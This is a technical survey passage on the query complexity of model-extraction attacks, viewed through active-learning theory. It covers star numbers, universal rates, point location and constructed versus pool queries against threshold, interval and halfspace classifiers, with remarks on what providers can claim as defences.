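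Zhou, Price and Nguyen study this setting in *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025). The victim is a logistic regression model on a finite set of inputs in $d$ dimensions. Each query returns a fresh random label that equals 1 with the model's probability $h^*(x)$, and the attacker may query the same input several times. The attacker aims to copy these probabilities, so the error of a surrogate $\hat h$ is the root mean square difference $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(\hat h(x) - h^*(x))^2]}$, not the disagreement rate.

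Exponential savings are still possible, as one example shows. The inputs are the integers from 1 to $N$, all equally likely, and the victim's probability rises from near 0 to near 1 around an unknown point. The target error is $\varepsilon = 1/(20\sqrt{N})$. An active learner can find the approximate point by binary search, sending each input several times and taking the majority label, and then fit the curve with a few more queries nearby. This takes on the order of $\log N \log\log N$ labels. Passive learning takes on the order of $N$, or $1/\varepsilon^2$, because only a few inputs near the rise carry much information about its position.

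The main theorem compares their algorithm with the best possible one for each problem instance. An instance consists of the set of inputs, their distribution, the class of logistic models and the target error and failure probability. Let $m^*$ be the smallest number of queries with which any algorithm can succeed on that instance, whichever member of the class is the victim. Zhou and colleagues show that their algorithm reaches an error of at most $17\varepsilon$ with probability at least 0.7, using a number of queries of order

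$$d^2 \cdot \mathrm{poly}(m^*) \cdot \mathrm{polylog}(1/\varepsilon),$$

where $m^*$ refers to target error $\varepsilon/2$ and failure probability 0.01, and the last factor also depends on $d$ and on the size of the inputs and parameters. Repeating the procedure raises the probability of success at a small extra cost. If the best algorithm for an instance needs only polylogarithmically many labels, then so does theirs, apart from the factor $d^2$. The bounds for CAL offer no such assurance, because $\theta$ can be large on instances where a better method would still save labels.

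The algorithm maintains a weight for every candidate model. It picks the input where the weighted candidates differ most from their average prediction, sends it to the victim twice, and multiplies each candidate's weight by the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. Zhou and colleagues found that sending each input only once can fail. Suppose the true probability at $x$ is 1/2, and almost all the weight is split evenly between a candidate that predicts 0 and one that predicts 1. Their average is also 1/2, so a single label does not raise the true model's weight in expectation. With two labels, there is a 1/2 probability that they differ, which would rule out both wrong candidates.

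The theorem gives a very weak quantitative guarantee. The polynomial in the proof has degree 32, so even if the best algorithm needed only ten queries, the bound would exceed $10^{32}$. Zhou and colleagues believe the true dependence is quadratic or even linear, as it is in earlier results by Price and Zhou for finite classes with deterministic labels. Their algorithm also requires $m^*$, or an upper bound on it, as input to set the number of rounds, and they have not proved that it runs in polynomial time.

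The experiments used a simpler version, to which the theorem does not apply. On synthetic data with 100 features, it needed 601 queries to reach 82.5% accuracy on the training set, while random queries needed 961. On a standard dataset for predicting whether a molecule is a musk, it needed 249 queries to reach 92.5%, while random queries needed 676. It therefore reduced the number of queries by factors of 1.6 and 2.7, which is far from an exponential saving. However, these accuracy targets are modest, and the bounds for halfspaces also guarantee little saving at such accuracies.

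For model extraction, the result mainly concerns providers who randomize their answers as a defence. If the provider draws a new random label for every query, an attacker can average out the noise by repeating queries, and the exponential saving remains, at least in the example with $N$ integers. A provider could prevent this by fixing the random label for each input, but the theorem assumes fresh labels and does not cover that case. If the provider always returns the more likely label, a logistic regression is a linear classifier, so CAL and the margin-based methods apply directly.

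## Lower bounds when the victim belongs to the attacker's class

When the disagreement coefficient $\theta$ is close to its maximum of $1/\varepsilon$, the bound for CAL does not guarantee any saving over random queries. For many common classes, every method that relies on pool queries, not just CAL, needs about $1/\varepsilon$ of them in the worst case over victims and distributions.

### A detector that flags one input in 1,000

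Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the victim flags an input (gives it label 1) if it lies in some interval $[a, b]$. The class of intervals has VC dimension 2, only one more than the class of thresholds. Let $w = b - a$ be the share of inputs that the victim flags.

To find $\theta$, consider the ball of radius $r$ around the victim. If $r < w$, every interval in the ball overlaps the victim's, because an interval elsewhere would disagree with it on at least $w$. The endpoints can then move by at most $r$, so members of the ball disagree only on inputs within $r$ of $a$ or $b$, which have a total probability of at most $4r$. If $r \geq w$, the ball also contains tiny intervals anywhere on the line. The region of disagreement is then the whole line, and its probability divided by $r$ is largest at $r = w$, where it equals $1/w$. So for any $\varepsilon$ below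 $w$, and an interval that is not right at the edge of the line,

$$\theta = \max(4,\ 1/w).$$

A victim that flags half of all inputs has $\theta = 4$, while one that flags one input in 1,000 has $\theta = 1{,}000$.

The attacker makes these queries while looking for a first flagged input. Until it finds one, every answer is 0, and a short interval in any gap between the queried inputs still fits all the answers. CAL therefore cannot infer any labels and queries every input it draws. Since each input has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flagged, the search takes 1,000 queries on average, and about 3,000 for a 95% chance of success.

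The attacker then locates $a$ and $b$ with two binary searches, one on each side of the flagged input. For a disagreement rate of 0.0001, each search takes at most 14 queries, so the whole attack takes about 1,028 queries, compared with about 20,000 for a passive attacker.

No other method can shorten the search by much. If we divide the line into 1,000 slots of width 0.001, and the victim's interval is equally likely to be any of them, then each answer of 0 rules out one slot. Any attacker therefore needs about 500 queries on average to hit the right one. This holds for both synthesized and pool queries.

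If $w$ can take any value, the hardest victim for a given $\varepsilon$ flags a share of inputs only slightly above $\varepsilon$, and finding its interval takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ queries. Active learning of intervals therefore has the same worst-case dependence on $\varepsilon$ as passive learning. Victims with $w \leq \varepsilon$ need no queries, because a surrogate that flags nothing already has an error of at most $\varepsilon$. For the detector with $w = 0.001$, such a surrogate has 99.9% fidelity. Overall fidelity is therefore a poor measure of theft when the victim detects rare events, and a provider should also check how often a surrogate agrees with the victim on flagged inputs.

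### The value of one known positive

An attacker who already has an input that the victim flags does not need to search for one. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues point out in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) that people building classifiers for rare classes often start with such an example. A random batch of text is unlikely to contain any hate speech, but a web search quickly finds some.

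Suppose the attacker knows one flagged input $x_1$. Only intervals that contain $x_1$ remain possible, and for these Beygelzimer and colleagues give the bound $\theta \leq 4$ under the uniform distribution, however small $w$ is. The attacker now has to find one threshold on each side of $x_1$. In the example, the attacker uses one query to confirm the label of $x_1$ and at most 28 for the two binary searches, so knowing $x_1$ reduces the total from about 1,028 queries to at most 29.

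Seeds are probably easy to get in many of the cases that worry providers. Someone who wants to evade a malware detector presumably has some malware, and a customer whose payment was blocked has an input that the fraud detector flags.

If the victim flags several separate regions, the attacker needs a seed in each. Beygelzimer and colleagues study this case with an algorithm that uses both label queries and searches. In a search, a person looks for an input that all remaining classifiers get wrong. The algorithm starts with the classifier that flags nothing and allows more intervals when a search shows that the current number is too small. Once it has flagged inputs from $k$ intervals and unflagged inputs between them, the disagreement coefficient for unions of $k$ intervals is at most $4k$. For a victim with $k$ intervals, the algorithm makes at most $k + \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ searches.

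An attacker can search its own data in a similar way if it can guess which inputs the victim would flag. But if the victim flags both stolen cards and fake merchants, an attacker who only has examples of stolen cards still has to find the region for fake merchants by trial and error.

### The star number

Intervals are hard to learn because a victim that flags nothing has many variants that each flag one input, and an answer of 0 rules out only one of these variants. Hanneke and Yang define a general measure of this difficulty, called the star number. The star number $\mathfrak{s}$ of a class $H$ is the largest $s$ for which there are inputs $x_1, \dots, x_s$ and classifiers $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_s$ in $H$ such that, for every $i \geq 1$, $h_i$ disagrees with $h_0$ on $x_i$ and on none of the other $s - 1$ inputs. If $s$ can be arbitrarily large, $\mathfrak{s} = \infty$.

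A large star number gives a lower bound. Take $m$ inputs from such a set, with $m$ slightly below $1/\varepsilon$ (or equal to $\mathfrak{s}$ if that is smaller), and give each probability $1/m$. A surrogate that is wrong on even one of them has a disagreement rate of at least $1/m$, which is more than $\varepsilon$, so the attacker must find out which input, if any, the victim labels differently from $h_0$. If it stops after querying half of the inputs and every answer matched $h_0$, it cannot tell which of the other half, if any, the victim flips. The attacker therefore needs on the order of $\min(\mathfrak{s}, 1/\varepsilon)$ queries.

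Let $\Lambda(\varepsilon)$ be the number of pool queries that the best method needs against the worst victim in $H$ and the worst distribution. Hanneke and Yang prove that for $\varepsilon < 1/9$ and $\delta < 1/3$,

$$\max\left\{\min\left\{\mathfrak{s}, \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right\},\ d,\ \log\min\left\{\frac{1}{\varepsilon}, |H|\right\}\right\} \;\lesssim\; \Lambda(\varepsilon) \;\lesssim\; \min\left\{\mathfrak{s},\ \frac{d}{\varepsilon},\ \frac{\mathfrak{s}\,d}{\log \mathfrak{s}}\right\}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon},$$

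where $|H|$ is the number of classifiers in the class and $\lesssim$ leaves out constant factors. If $\mathfrak{s}$ is finite, the upper bound grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. If $\mathfrak{s}$ is infinite, the lower bound is of order $1/\varepsilon$. Over all distributions, then, pool-based learning achieves exponential savings exactly when the star number is finite.

When the star number is infinite, the two bounds still differ by a factor of $d$ and a logarithm. Hanneke and Yang construct classes near each end of this range, so no formula in $\mathfrak{s}$ and $d$ alone can close the gap. Linear classifiers are at the upper end. In the worst case, they require a number of pool queries proportional to the number of features times $1/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, as in passive learning.

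For thresholds, $\mathfrak{s} = 2$. Moving the threshold can flip the label of the nearest input on either side, but flipping a farther input also flips the nearer one. Intervals have $\mathfrak{s} = \infty$, because however many points are chosen, an interval can contain any one of them and exclude the rest. If every interval must have width at least $w$, the star number lies between $\lfloor 2/w \rfloor$ and $\lfloor 2/w \rfloor + 2$. The points in the set can be as close as about $w/2$, since an interval of width $w$ centred on one of them just misses its neighbours.

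The star number also tells the attacker how bad $\theta$ can get. Its largest value over all distributions and all victims in the class is

$$\sup\, \theta(\varepsilon) = \min\left\{\mathfrak{s}, \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right\}.$$

For thresholds, $\theta$ reaches its maximum of 2 under the uniform distribution. For intervals of width at least 0.001, its maximum is about 2,000, twice its value under the uniform distribution. Hanneke and Yang show that most other complexity measures from the active learning literature have the same worst-case value, including the subset size that Wiener and colleagues used to improve on the bound from $\theta$. Replacing $\theta$ with one of these measures may give a better bound for a particular distribution, but the star number still matters in the worst case.

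### Halfspaces and the convex curve

Linear classifiers in two or more dimensions also have an infinite star number. To see this, place $n$ points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ at equal distances on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. For each $i$, the linear classifier that flags $x$ when

$$x_i \cdot x \geq \cos(\pi/n)$$

flags $x_i$ and none of the other points, because its nearest neighbours lie at an angle of $2\pi/n$ from it. In other words, a straight line can cut off any one point from the rest. A line that misses the circle altogether gives the classifier $h_0$ that flags nothing. Since this works for every $n$, $\mathfrak{s} = \infty$. Wang and Dughmi describe the same construction for a general convex curve, as a way to embed the interval problem in the plane.

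If the inputs are 1,000 such points, all equally likely, an attacker who wants more than 99.9% fidelity has to label every one correctly. When the victim flags a single random point, the attacker needs about 500 pool queries on average to find it. An attacker who can also query points off the curve can find the line much faster.

Real data can look somewhat like this. If a provider scales two-feature inputs to unit length, the inputs lie on a circle, and a linear classifier flags one arc of it. Copying a classifier that flags a very short arc is then the interval problem again.

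The construction also works for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin in three or more dimensions, since the circle can lie in a plane that does not contain the origin. The halfspaces in the 64-dimensional example therefore have an infinite star number, even though margin-based methods need only about $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries there. The two results are compatible because they assume different input distributions. In the example, inputs are uniform on the sphere, so a halfspace through the origin labels exactly half of them positive, and the attacker finds a positive after two queries on average. The lower bound of order $1/\varepsilon$ comes from a distribution concentrated on the circle.

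### Fixing the victim and letting $\varepsilon$ shrink

The worst case in all these lower bounds depends on $\varepsilon$. The table gives the approximate number of queries needed to copy an interval by random search followed by binary search. A zero means a surrogate that flags nothing is within $\varepsilon$ of the victim.

| Share flagged $w$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ | $\varepsilon = 0.000001$ |
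|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24 | 38 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 1,028 | 1,040 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 100,040 |
| Passive attacker, $w$ above $\varepsilon$ | 200 | 20,000 | 2,000,000 |

Each of the first three rows is for a single victim. Once the attacker has found a flagged input, making the surrogate 100 times more precise takes only 12 to 14 more queries. Each column compares victims at one value of $\varepsilon$. The victim that requires the most queries, about $1/\varepsilon$, is always one with $w$ just above $\varepsilon$. No single victim requires $1/\varepsilon$ queries for every $\varepsilon$.

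Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan (2010), in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, proved that for any class of finite VC dimension and any distribution $D$, there is an active learner whose label complexity is $o(1/\varepsilon)$ for every victim in the class, meaning that the number of labels divided by $1/\varepsilon$ tends to zero as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. They also obtained exponential savings under the uniform distribution for intervals and for linear classifiers with any offset, although earlier analyses had suggested that active learning might not help with either.

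The worst-case theorem and this one differ in the order of their quantifiers. Write $\hat h_n$ for the surrogate after $n$ queries and $R(n)$ for a rate such as $1/n$ or $e^{-n}$. A uniform guarantee has the form

$$\exists\, C, c > 0 \;\; \forall\, (D, f^*): \quad \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{err}(\hat h_n)] \leq C\,R(cn) \;\text{ for all } n,$$

and a universal guarantee has the form

$$\forall\, (D, f^*) \;\; \exists\, C, c > 0: \quad \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{err}(\hat h_n)] \leq C\,R(cn) \;\text{ for all } n.$$

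Universal and uniform guarantees both require the same algorithm to work for every $D$ and $f^*$. In a universal guarantee, however, the constants may depend on the victim, so they can account for the $1/w$ queries that the search needs. A uniform guarantee must use one pair of constants for all $w$, and no pair gives an exponential rate because $w$ can be arbitrarily small.

A universal guarantee may also be of little use to an attacker who wants to know whether the copy is good. After 500 queries that all return 0, the victim may flag nothing, so that a surrogate that flags nothing is perfect, or it may flag one input in 1,000. Balcan and colleagues distinguish the labels needed to find a good classifier from those needed to find one and verify that it is good. If the victim flags nothing, finding a good classifier takes no labels, while verifying a disagreement rate of $\varepsilon$ takes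 on the order of $1/\varepsilon$. To be 95% sure that the victim flags less than one input in 1,000, the attacker needs about 3,000 random queries that all return 0. CAL verifies its own result, so it also needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels in this case.

### Activized learning and universal rates

The 2010 result allows the learner to be designed for one particular distribution, which an attacker usually does not know. Hanneke removed this dependence on the distribution in *Activized Learning* (2012). An activizer is a procedure that turns a given passive learning algorithm into an active one that needs a vanishing fraction of the labels as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, up to a constant factor in $\varepsilon$. This must hold for every victim and distribution on which the passive algorithm's label complexity is finite but grows faster than any power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. He proves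 that for every class of finite VC dimension, a single activizer works for all passive algorithms.

In Hanneke's procedure for intervals, an attacker with $n$ queries uses half of them on random inputs. If the victim flags none of these inputs, the attacker returns the surrogate that flags nothing. Otherwise, the attacker uses two binary searches to infer the labels of a pool of about $2^{n/4-1}$ inputs, then trains the passive algorithm on the whole pool. With 100 queries, the attacker can label about 17 million inputs this way if the victim flags at least one of the first 50.

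Other classes need a more general way to guess labels before the evidence is conclusive. *Universal Rates for Active Learning* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends Hanneke's method for doing this. Suppose again that every answer so far was 0, and consider a new input $x$. If $x$ has label 1, the victim's interval must lie in the narrow gap around $x$, which settles the labels of nearly all other inputs. If $x$ has label 0, the interval could still be almost anywhere. The attacker guesses 0 because that label leaves more possibilities open. For other classes, it compares, under each possible label of $x$, the probability that the remaining classifiers can label $k$ random inputs in every possible way, and it queries the victim only if the comparison is not clear enough. These guesses are correct once $n$ is large enough, but how large depends on the victim and the distribution.

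Hanneke and colleagues also prove that every class has one of four kinds of universal rate. The disagreement rate can fall arbitrarily fast, as for thresholds on the integers, or exponentially in $n$, as for thresholds and intervals on the real line. For other classes, such as linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, it falls faster than $1/n$, but only barely faster for some victims and distributions. For the rest, such as the class of all classifiers, it can fall arbitrarily slowly. Active learning improves on the passive rate in every case except the last.

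After the attacker finds a flagged input, the difficulty can return for linear classifiers but not for intervals. The class of intervals that flag a known input has a star number of only 4. For linear classifiers, Hanneke and colleagues show that there are sequences of ever larger sets of points such that, whichever point in one set turns out to be flipped, the classifiers that fit all the labels so far can still flip any single point in the next set. They spread the distribution over such a sequence to obtain single victims for which the savings never become exponential.

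| Class | Star number | Worst victim and distribution | Fixed victim and distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 2 | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Intervals of width at least $w$ | about $2/w$ | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, with a factor up to about $2/w$ | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| All intervals | infinite | at least $1/\varepsilon$ | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Linear classifiers, two or more dimensions | infinite | at least $1/\varepsilon$ | $o(1/\varepsilon)$, sometimes barely below $1/\varepsilon$ |

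The distributions behind the last entry are very artificial and unlikely to arise for a deployed linear classifier. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether the same four rates apply if the learner knows the input distribution.

### What a provider can claim

A provider that runs a linear classifier can claim that no attack limited to pool queries is guaranteed to succeed with far fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ queries against every linear victim and every distribution. This doesn't imply that the provider's own classifier takes many queries to copy. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions and the classifier flags about half of them, an attacker may need only a few hundred queries for 99% fidelity, as in the 64-dimensional example.

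No lower bound can hold for one specific victim, because an attacker who happens to guess it needs no queries. A lower bound requires a set of alternatives that the attacker cannot rule out in advance, as in the argument with 1,000 slots. There, an attacker that considers all the slots equally likely and has no flagged input needs about 500 queries on average. The provider can estimate $w$ from its own logs, but it has to argue separately that attackers have no flagged input, and a single blocked transaction could be one.

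A finite star number is bad for the provider because the upper bound on the attacker's queries then holds for every victim and every distribution. For thresholds, the provider has to assume that theft takes few queries. For intervals of width at least 0.001, the star number is about 2,000, so the bound still allows for a search that takes many queries.

The results for a fixed victim show that choosing queries eventually beats random queries by a growing factor, but not how many queries an attacker must make before the saving appears. They therefore don't show that an attacker can copy the provider's classifier with few queries at any particular fidelity. For example, if a detector flags one input in a million and the provider limits each customer to 10,000 queries, an attacker without a seed has only about a 1% chance of finding a flagged input.

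## What the attacker gains by constructing inputs

The lower bound of order $1/\varepsilon$ for linear classifiers does not apply to an attacker who also sends inputs that no customer would send. In the example with 1,000 points on a circle, such inputs reduce the number of queries the attacker needs from about 500 to ten.

The victim there flags $x$ when $x_i \cdot x \geq \cos(\pi/1000)$, and the attacker doesn't know $i$. Suppose it sends the point $Ru$, where $u$ is a direction and $R$ is very large. The victim flags this point if

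$$x_i \cdot u \geq \frac{\cos(\pi/1000)}{R}.$$

The right-hand side is almost zero, so the label shows whether $x_i$ lies in the half of the circle centred on $u$. That leaves 500 candidates. A second distant point, at right angles to the first, leaves 250. Ten labels are enough because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

This works only because there are inputs off the circle. Intervals on a line have no such extra inputs, since every input lies on the line. Wang and Dughmi contrast the two classes for this reason. With constructed inputs, the worst-case label complexity of linear classifiers in the plane drops from $1/\varepsilon$ to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, while that of intervals stays at $1/\varepsilon$. A decision tree with two splits on one feature or a small neural network can represent an interval, so constructing inputs doesn't bring exponential savings for trees or networks in the worst case either.

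### Point location

For linear classifiers the savings extend to any number of features and any distribution. The proof goes through a problem from computational geometry called point location: given $N$ points and an unknown halfspace, find the label of every point with as few queries as possible, where a query may be any point at all. (Geometers usually picture it the other way round. Each of the $N$ points becomes a hyperplane, the halfspace becomes a point, and the task is to find which cell between the hyperplanes contains it.)

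A solution to this problem gives an attack. The attacker draws $N \approx (d/\varepsilon)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ natural inputs, finds all their labels by point location, and outputs any halfspace that fits. This surrogate is as good as that of a passive attacker who queried every input. If the number of queries grows only with $\log N$, the attacker needs roughly $\log N$ queries instead of the passive attacker's $N$.

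Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *Point Location and Active Learning*, gave the first nearly optimal method. Their bound on the label complexity is

$$O\!\left(d \log^2 d \,\log\frac{d}{\varepsilon\delta}\right),$$

for every distribution, whether or not the victim's boundary passes through the origin. No method can do much better, because halfspaces can split $N$ points in about $N^d$ ways and each answer has only two or three possible values, so some victim requires on the order of $d \log N$ queries. The best earlier method needed about $d^2 \log N$.

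Take a victim that labels $x$ by the sign of $w^* \cdot x$. A label reveals only a sign, but the attacker can measure sizes by comparing inputs with a reference point $x_0$ that the victim labels positive. For any vector $v$, the label of the constructed input $v - \alpha x_0$ shows whether

$$\frac{w^* \cdot v}{w^* \cdot x_0} \geq \alpha,$$

and a binary search over $\alpha$ finds the ratio on the left to any precision. The attacker does this for $d$ perpendicular vectors. Every input in the sample is a weighted sum of these vectors, so the attacker can now estimate the same ratio for each input and infer its label without sending it. This fails only for inputs so close to the boundary that the estimate could have either sign.

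To limit how many inputs are that close to the boundary, the attacker first stretches the space with an invertible linear map. This changes no labels as long as the attacker reverses the map before sending a query. Hopkins and colleagues choose a map that spreads a large enough part of the sample about equally in all directions. The average squared distance from the boundary is then about $1/d$, whichever halfspace the victim is.

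The share of inputs far from the boundary may still be as small as $1/d$. Running $d$ binary searches each time to label so few inputs would again take on the order of $d^2$ queries in total. Hopkins and colleagues avoid this by using the inputs close to the boundary. If only a share of about $k/d$ is far away, the rest span all but about $k$ directions, and $w^*$ has almost no component along the directions they span. The attacker therefore needs binary searches along only the remaining $k$ or so. Labelling a share $k/d$ takes about $k$ queries up to logarithmic factors, so labelling most of the sample takes about $d$ queries whatever $k$ is. Each run can make mistakes, so the attacker repeats the procedure with different weights on the inputs and takes a majority vote.

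With all constants set to one and logarithms to base 2, the bound for 64 features is about 29,000 labels at 99% fidelity and 44,000 at 99.99%. With constants again set to one, a passive attacker using random queries needs 6,400 and 640,000, so the bound is lower only above about 99.8% fidelity. Actual attacks are likely to need fewer labels than the bound. Hopkins and colleagues mention earlier heuristics that seemed to achieve $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$ in experiments, although nobody had proved that they do.

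For two features, Wang and Dughmi give a simpler proof with explicit numbers. It uses a centerpoint of the sample, which is a point such that every halfplane containing it contains at least a third of the sample. The attacker draws a large square around this point and queries the corners. If three corners have the same label, so does the whole triangle between them, which contains the centerpoint and thus at least a third of the sample. Otherwise the attacker also queries the centerpoint and the midpoints of two opposite edges. Each round of at most seven queries determines the labels of at least a twelfth of the inputs that are still unlabelled. A sample of 10,000 inputs therefore takes at most 106 rounds, or 742 queries.

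### Rare positives and far-away inputs

Constructed inputs can also remove the long search for a first flagged input. Suppose natural inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 64 dimensions and a linear detector flags one in a million, so it flags $x$ when $w^* \cdot x \geq 4.75$ for a unit vector $w^*$. An attacker can pick a random unit vector $u$ and send $1000u$ and $-1000u$ instead of searching a pool. The threshold of 4.75 hardly matters at this scale, so the detector flags exactly one of the two inputs for about 97% of directions.

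Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, warn that such queries are very fragile. Natural inputs almost never occur that far out, so a provider could return arbitrary labels there, or reject the input, without affecting customers. The paper cites an earlier lower bound for this situation. If the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere and the attacker cannot leave it, finding a first example from the rare class takes on the order of $1/p$ queries, where $p$ is the share of inputs in that class. The bound for the unit ball is only slightly weaker. A simple range check may therefore protect a linear detector better than a modest limit on queries, unless the attacker already has a flagged input.

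### Which classes become easy?

With pool queries, exponential savings are possible in the worst case exactly when the star number is finite. Wang and Dughmi looked for a similar criterion for constructed inputs. A natural starting point is the teaching dimension, the number of labelled examples a teacher who knows the victim must show to leave only one possible labelling of a given sample. If the examples must come from the sample, the largest value of this number is the smaller of the star number and the sample size.

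Wang and Dughmi let the teacher construct examples instead. For linear classifiers on $d$ features in the unit cube, at most $d \cdot 2^d$ examples are needed for any large sample, whereas for intervals the number grows with the sample size. These results agree with what is known about both classes, but the criterion fails for a class that Wang and Dughmi constructed.

Every victim in this class takes two features and flags the inputs below a boundary that is flat except for one triangular bump. The height of the flat part is different for every victim. The bump has $k$ possible positions, each shared by $2^k$ victims, and neighbouring heights go with different positions. A teacher can identify the victim with two points, one just above the flat part and one just below it. An attacker doesn't know where to put those points, but it can test the bump positions one at a time, which may take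 about $k$ queries, or run a binary search over all $k \cdot 2^k$ heights, which takes slightly more than $k$ (1,010 queries for 1,000 positions). Wang and Dughmi prove that combining the two methods reduces the number of queries by at most a constant factor. If the natural inputs are $k$ equally likely points, one inside each possible bump, a disagreement rate below $1/k$ requires finding the right position, so the label complexity grows as $1/\varepsilon$.

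Wang and Dughmi propose another measure, the synthesized halving dimension, which is the number of constructed queries, chosen in advance, that is enough to rule out half of the remaining possible labellings of a sample, whichever labellings remain. If this number stays bounded as the sample grows, the attacker can keep halving the possibilities, and the label complexity is logarithmic. They conjecture that the converse holds, but prove it only for classes in which an attacker can identify the labelling of any $m$ inputs with at most $\log_2 m$ queries plus a constant.

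Finite classes described by Wang and Dughmi give some reason to doubt the conjecture. Each class has $n 2^n$ classifiers, and $2n$ queries identify the victim, but no choice of fewer than $n/2$ queries is guaranteed to eliminate even half of the candidates. The early queries only determine which of $n$ groups the victim belongs to, and the later ones are far more informative. It is not known whether an infinite class can behave like this, so a provider has no general test for whether its model class resists constructed queries.

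### When natural inputs can stand in for constructed ones

A large pool might contain a natural input close to any input the attacker would want to construct. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, works out when this is enough. For halfspaces through the origin, only an input's direction affects its label, and the result needs two conditions on the directions of natural inputs:

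- No hyperplane through the origin contains a positive share of the inputs.
- Every range of directions, however narrow, contains a positive share of the inputs if one also counts those pointing exactly the opposite way.

Under these conditions, an attacker with an unlimited pool needs at most

$$O\!\left(d \log^3 d \,\log\frac{d}{\varepsilon\delta}\right)$$

labels. This is the bound of Hopkins and colleagues with one more factor of $\log d$, and it depends on neither the distribution nor the victim. Victims with an offset are covered as well if the inputs have a positive probability of falling in every region of the space and no hyperplane contains a positive share of them. Gaussian inputs satisfy this.

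The attacker runs point location on a sample of natural inputs, but replaces each constructed query with an input from the pool. It waits for an input in nearly the desired direction and uses that input's label. It can also use an input in nearly the opposite direction and reverse the label. The second condition ensures that a suitable input eventually appears.

The replacement has a different label only if the victim's boundary passes between it and the desired query. The first condition lets the attacker work out how close the replacement has to be to the desired query. Under this condition, the share of inputs within a band around a hyperplane through the origin tends to zero as the band narrows, at a rate that holds for all such hyperplanes. The attacker can therefore use unlabelled inputs alone to find a width so small that probably none of the sampled inputs lies that close to the victim's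 boundary, wherever the boundary is. Some replacements still get the wrong label because the desired query was extremely close to the boundary. Sharma modifies the point-location algorithm to tolerate arbitrary answers in those cases, which accounts for the extra factor of $\log d$.

If either condition fails, there are distributions for which the pool attacker needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels and the constructing attacker needs only on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Without the second condition, Sharma can use an obstacle like the points on a circle. The inputs cluster around $m$ points on a curve, and each point is informative about only one of $m$ possible victims. At $\varepsilon = 1/(4m)$, a pool attacker needs at least $m/2$ labels even if it knows the distribution exactly, while an attacker that constructs inputs can identify the victim with at most $1 + \lceil \log_2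 m \rceil$ queries. For $m = 1{,}000$, the pool attacker needs at least 500 labels and the constructing attacker at most 11. The distribution can be smooth and symmetric but still have no inputs in the directions needed for a binary search.

The first condition is harder to see the need for. Suppose natural inputs occur in all directions, but a positive share of them lies exactly on one hyperplane, again clustered on $m$ points. The possible victims have boundaries that differ from this hyperplane only by a minute tilt. An input even slightly off the hyperplane gets the same label from nearly all of them, so it says almost nothing about the tilt. The attacker would need inputs exactly on the hyperplane between the $m$ points, which it can construct but never finds in the pool. Since the tilt can be arbitrarily small, no replacement is close enough for every victim. (Many individual distributions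 violate one of the conditions and are still easy. The conditions are necessary only for a guarantee that covers a whole family of distributions.)

The two conditions don't have to hold for the same distribution. Sharma shows that the attacker can send inputs from one source and measure fidelity on another, as long as the first covers all directions and the second puts zero probability on any hyperplane. An attacker could query the victim with varied public data while aiming for fidelity on customers' inputs, and would need only unlabelled examples of those inputs.

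### How large a pool?

In high dimensions, a random input is almost never a good replacement. If directions are uniformly distributed in 64 dimensions, the probability that a random input points within 10 degrees of a given direction is below $10^{-49}$, and the method needs replacements much closer than that. For the uniform distribution, margin-based methods need a similar number of labels but only about $d/\varepsilon$ unlabelled inputs. So Sharma's bound covers the number of labels needed when natural inputs are unlimited, and doesn't describe a practical attack on a model with dozens of features.

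Some of these labels are unavoidable. In three or more dimensions, for any number $U$ of natural inputs the attacker fixes in advance, there is a distribution satisfying both conditions for which the attacker needs at least $1/(10\varepsilon)$ labels. Sharma takes the clusters on a curve and adds a Gaussian component, from which each input is drawn with probability $1/(100U)$. The Gaussian inputs point in all directions, so an unlimited pool would eventually contain the useful ones. But an attacker who collects only $U$ inputs has a 99% chance of seeing no Gaussian inputs. Because the distribution depends on $U$, this doesn't give a single distribution that requires this many labels for every finite pool.

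The clusters are artificial, and the attacker may need fewer labels on a smoother distribution. Sharma considers densities $f$ with mean zero and equal, uncorrelated scales for which $f^{-1/a}$ is convex, a condition that allows the density to fall off as slowly as $\|x\|^{-a}$. For $a > d+1$, a pool whose size is fixed in advance is enough to achieve label complexity polylogarithmic in $1/\varepsilon$. For $d < a \leq d+1$, the worst case rises to about $\varepsilon^{-(d-2)/d}$, which is nearly the passive rate in 64 dimensions. For $a \leq d$, it is $1/\varepsilon$. If the density is also symmetric, a polylogarithmic number of labels suffices for all $a > d$. These results cover only boundaries through the mean.

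Once the boundary may have an offset, even Gaussian inputs are difficult. Let the victim flag a share $p$ of them. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that an attacker with a pool of $m$ inputs needs

$$\tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{d}{p \log m}\right)$$

labels to reach a disagreement rate of $p/2$, where the tilde hides factors logarithmic in $1/p$. The familiar argument about finding a first flagged input only gives $1/p$. The additional factor of nearly $d$ arises because a first flagged input hardly helps to find the second. In a high-dimensional Gaussian pool, almost all pairs of inputs are nearly perpendicular, so no other input in the pool resembles the flagged one closely. The attacker has to search again, and only after it has found about $d$ flagged inputs does their average point roughly in the direction of $w^*$.

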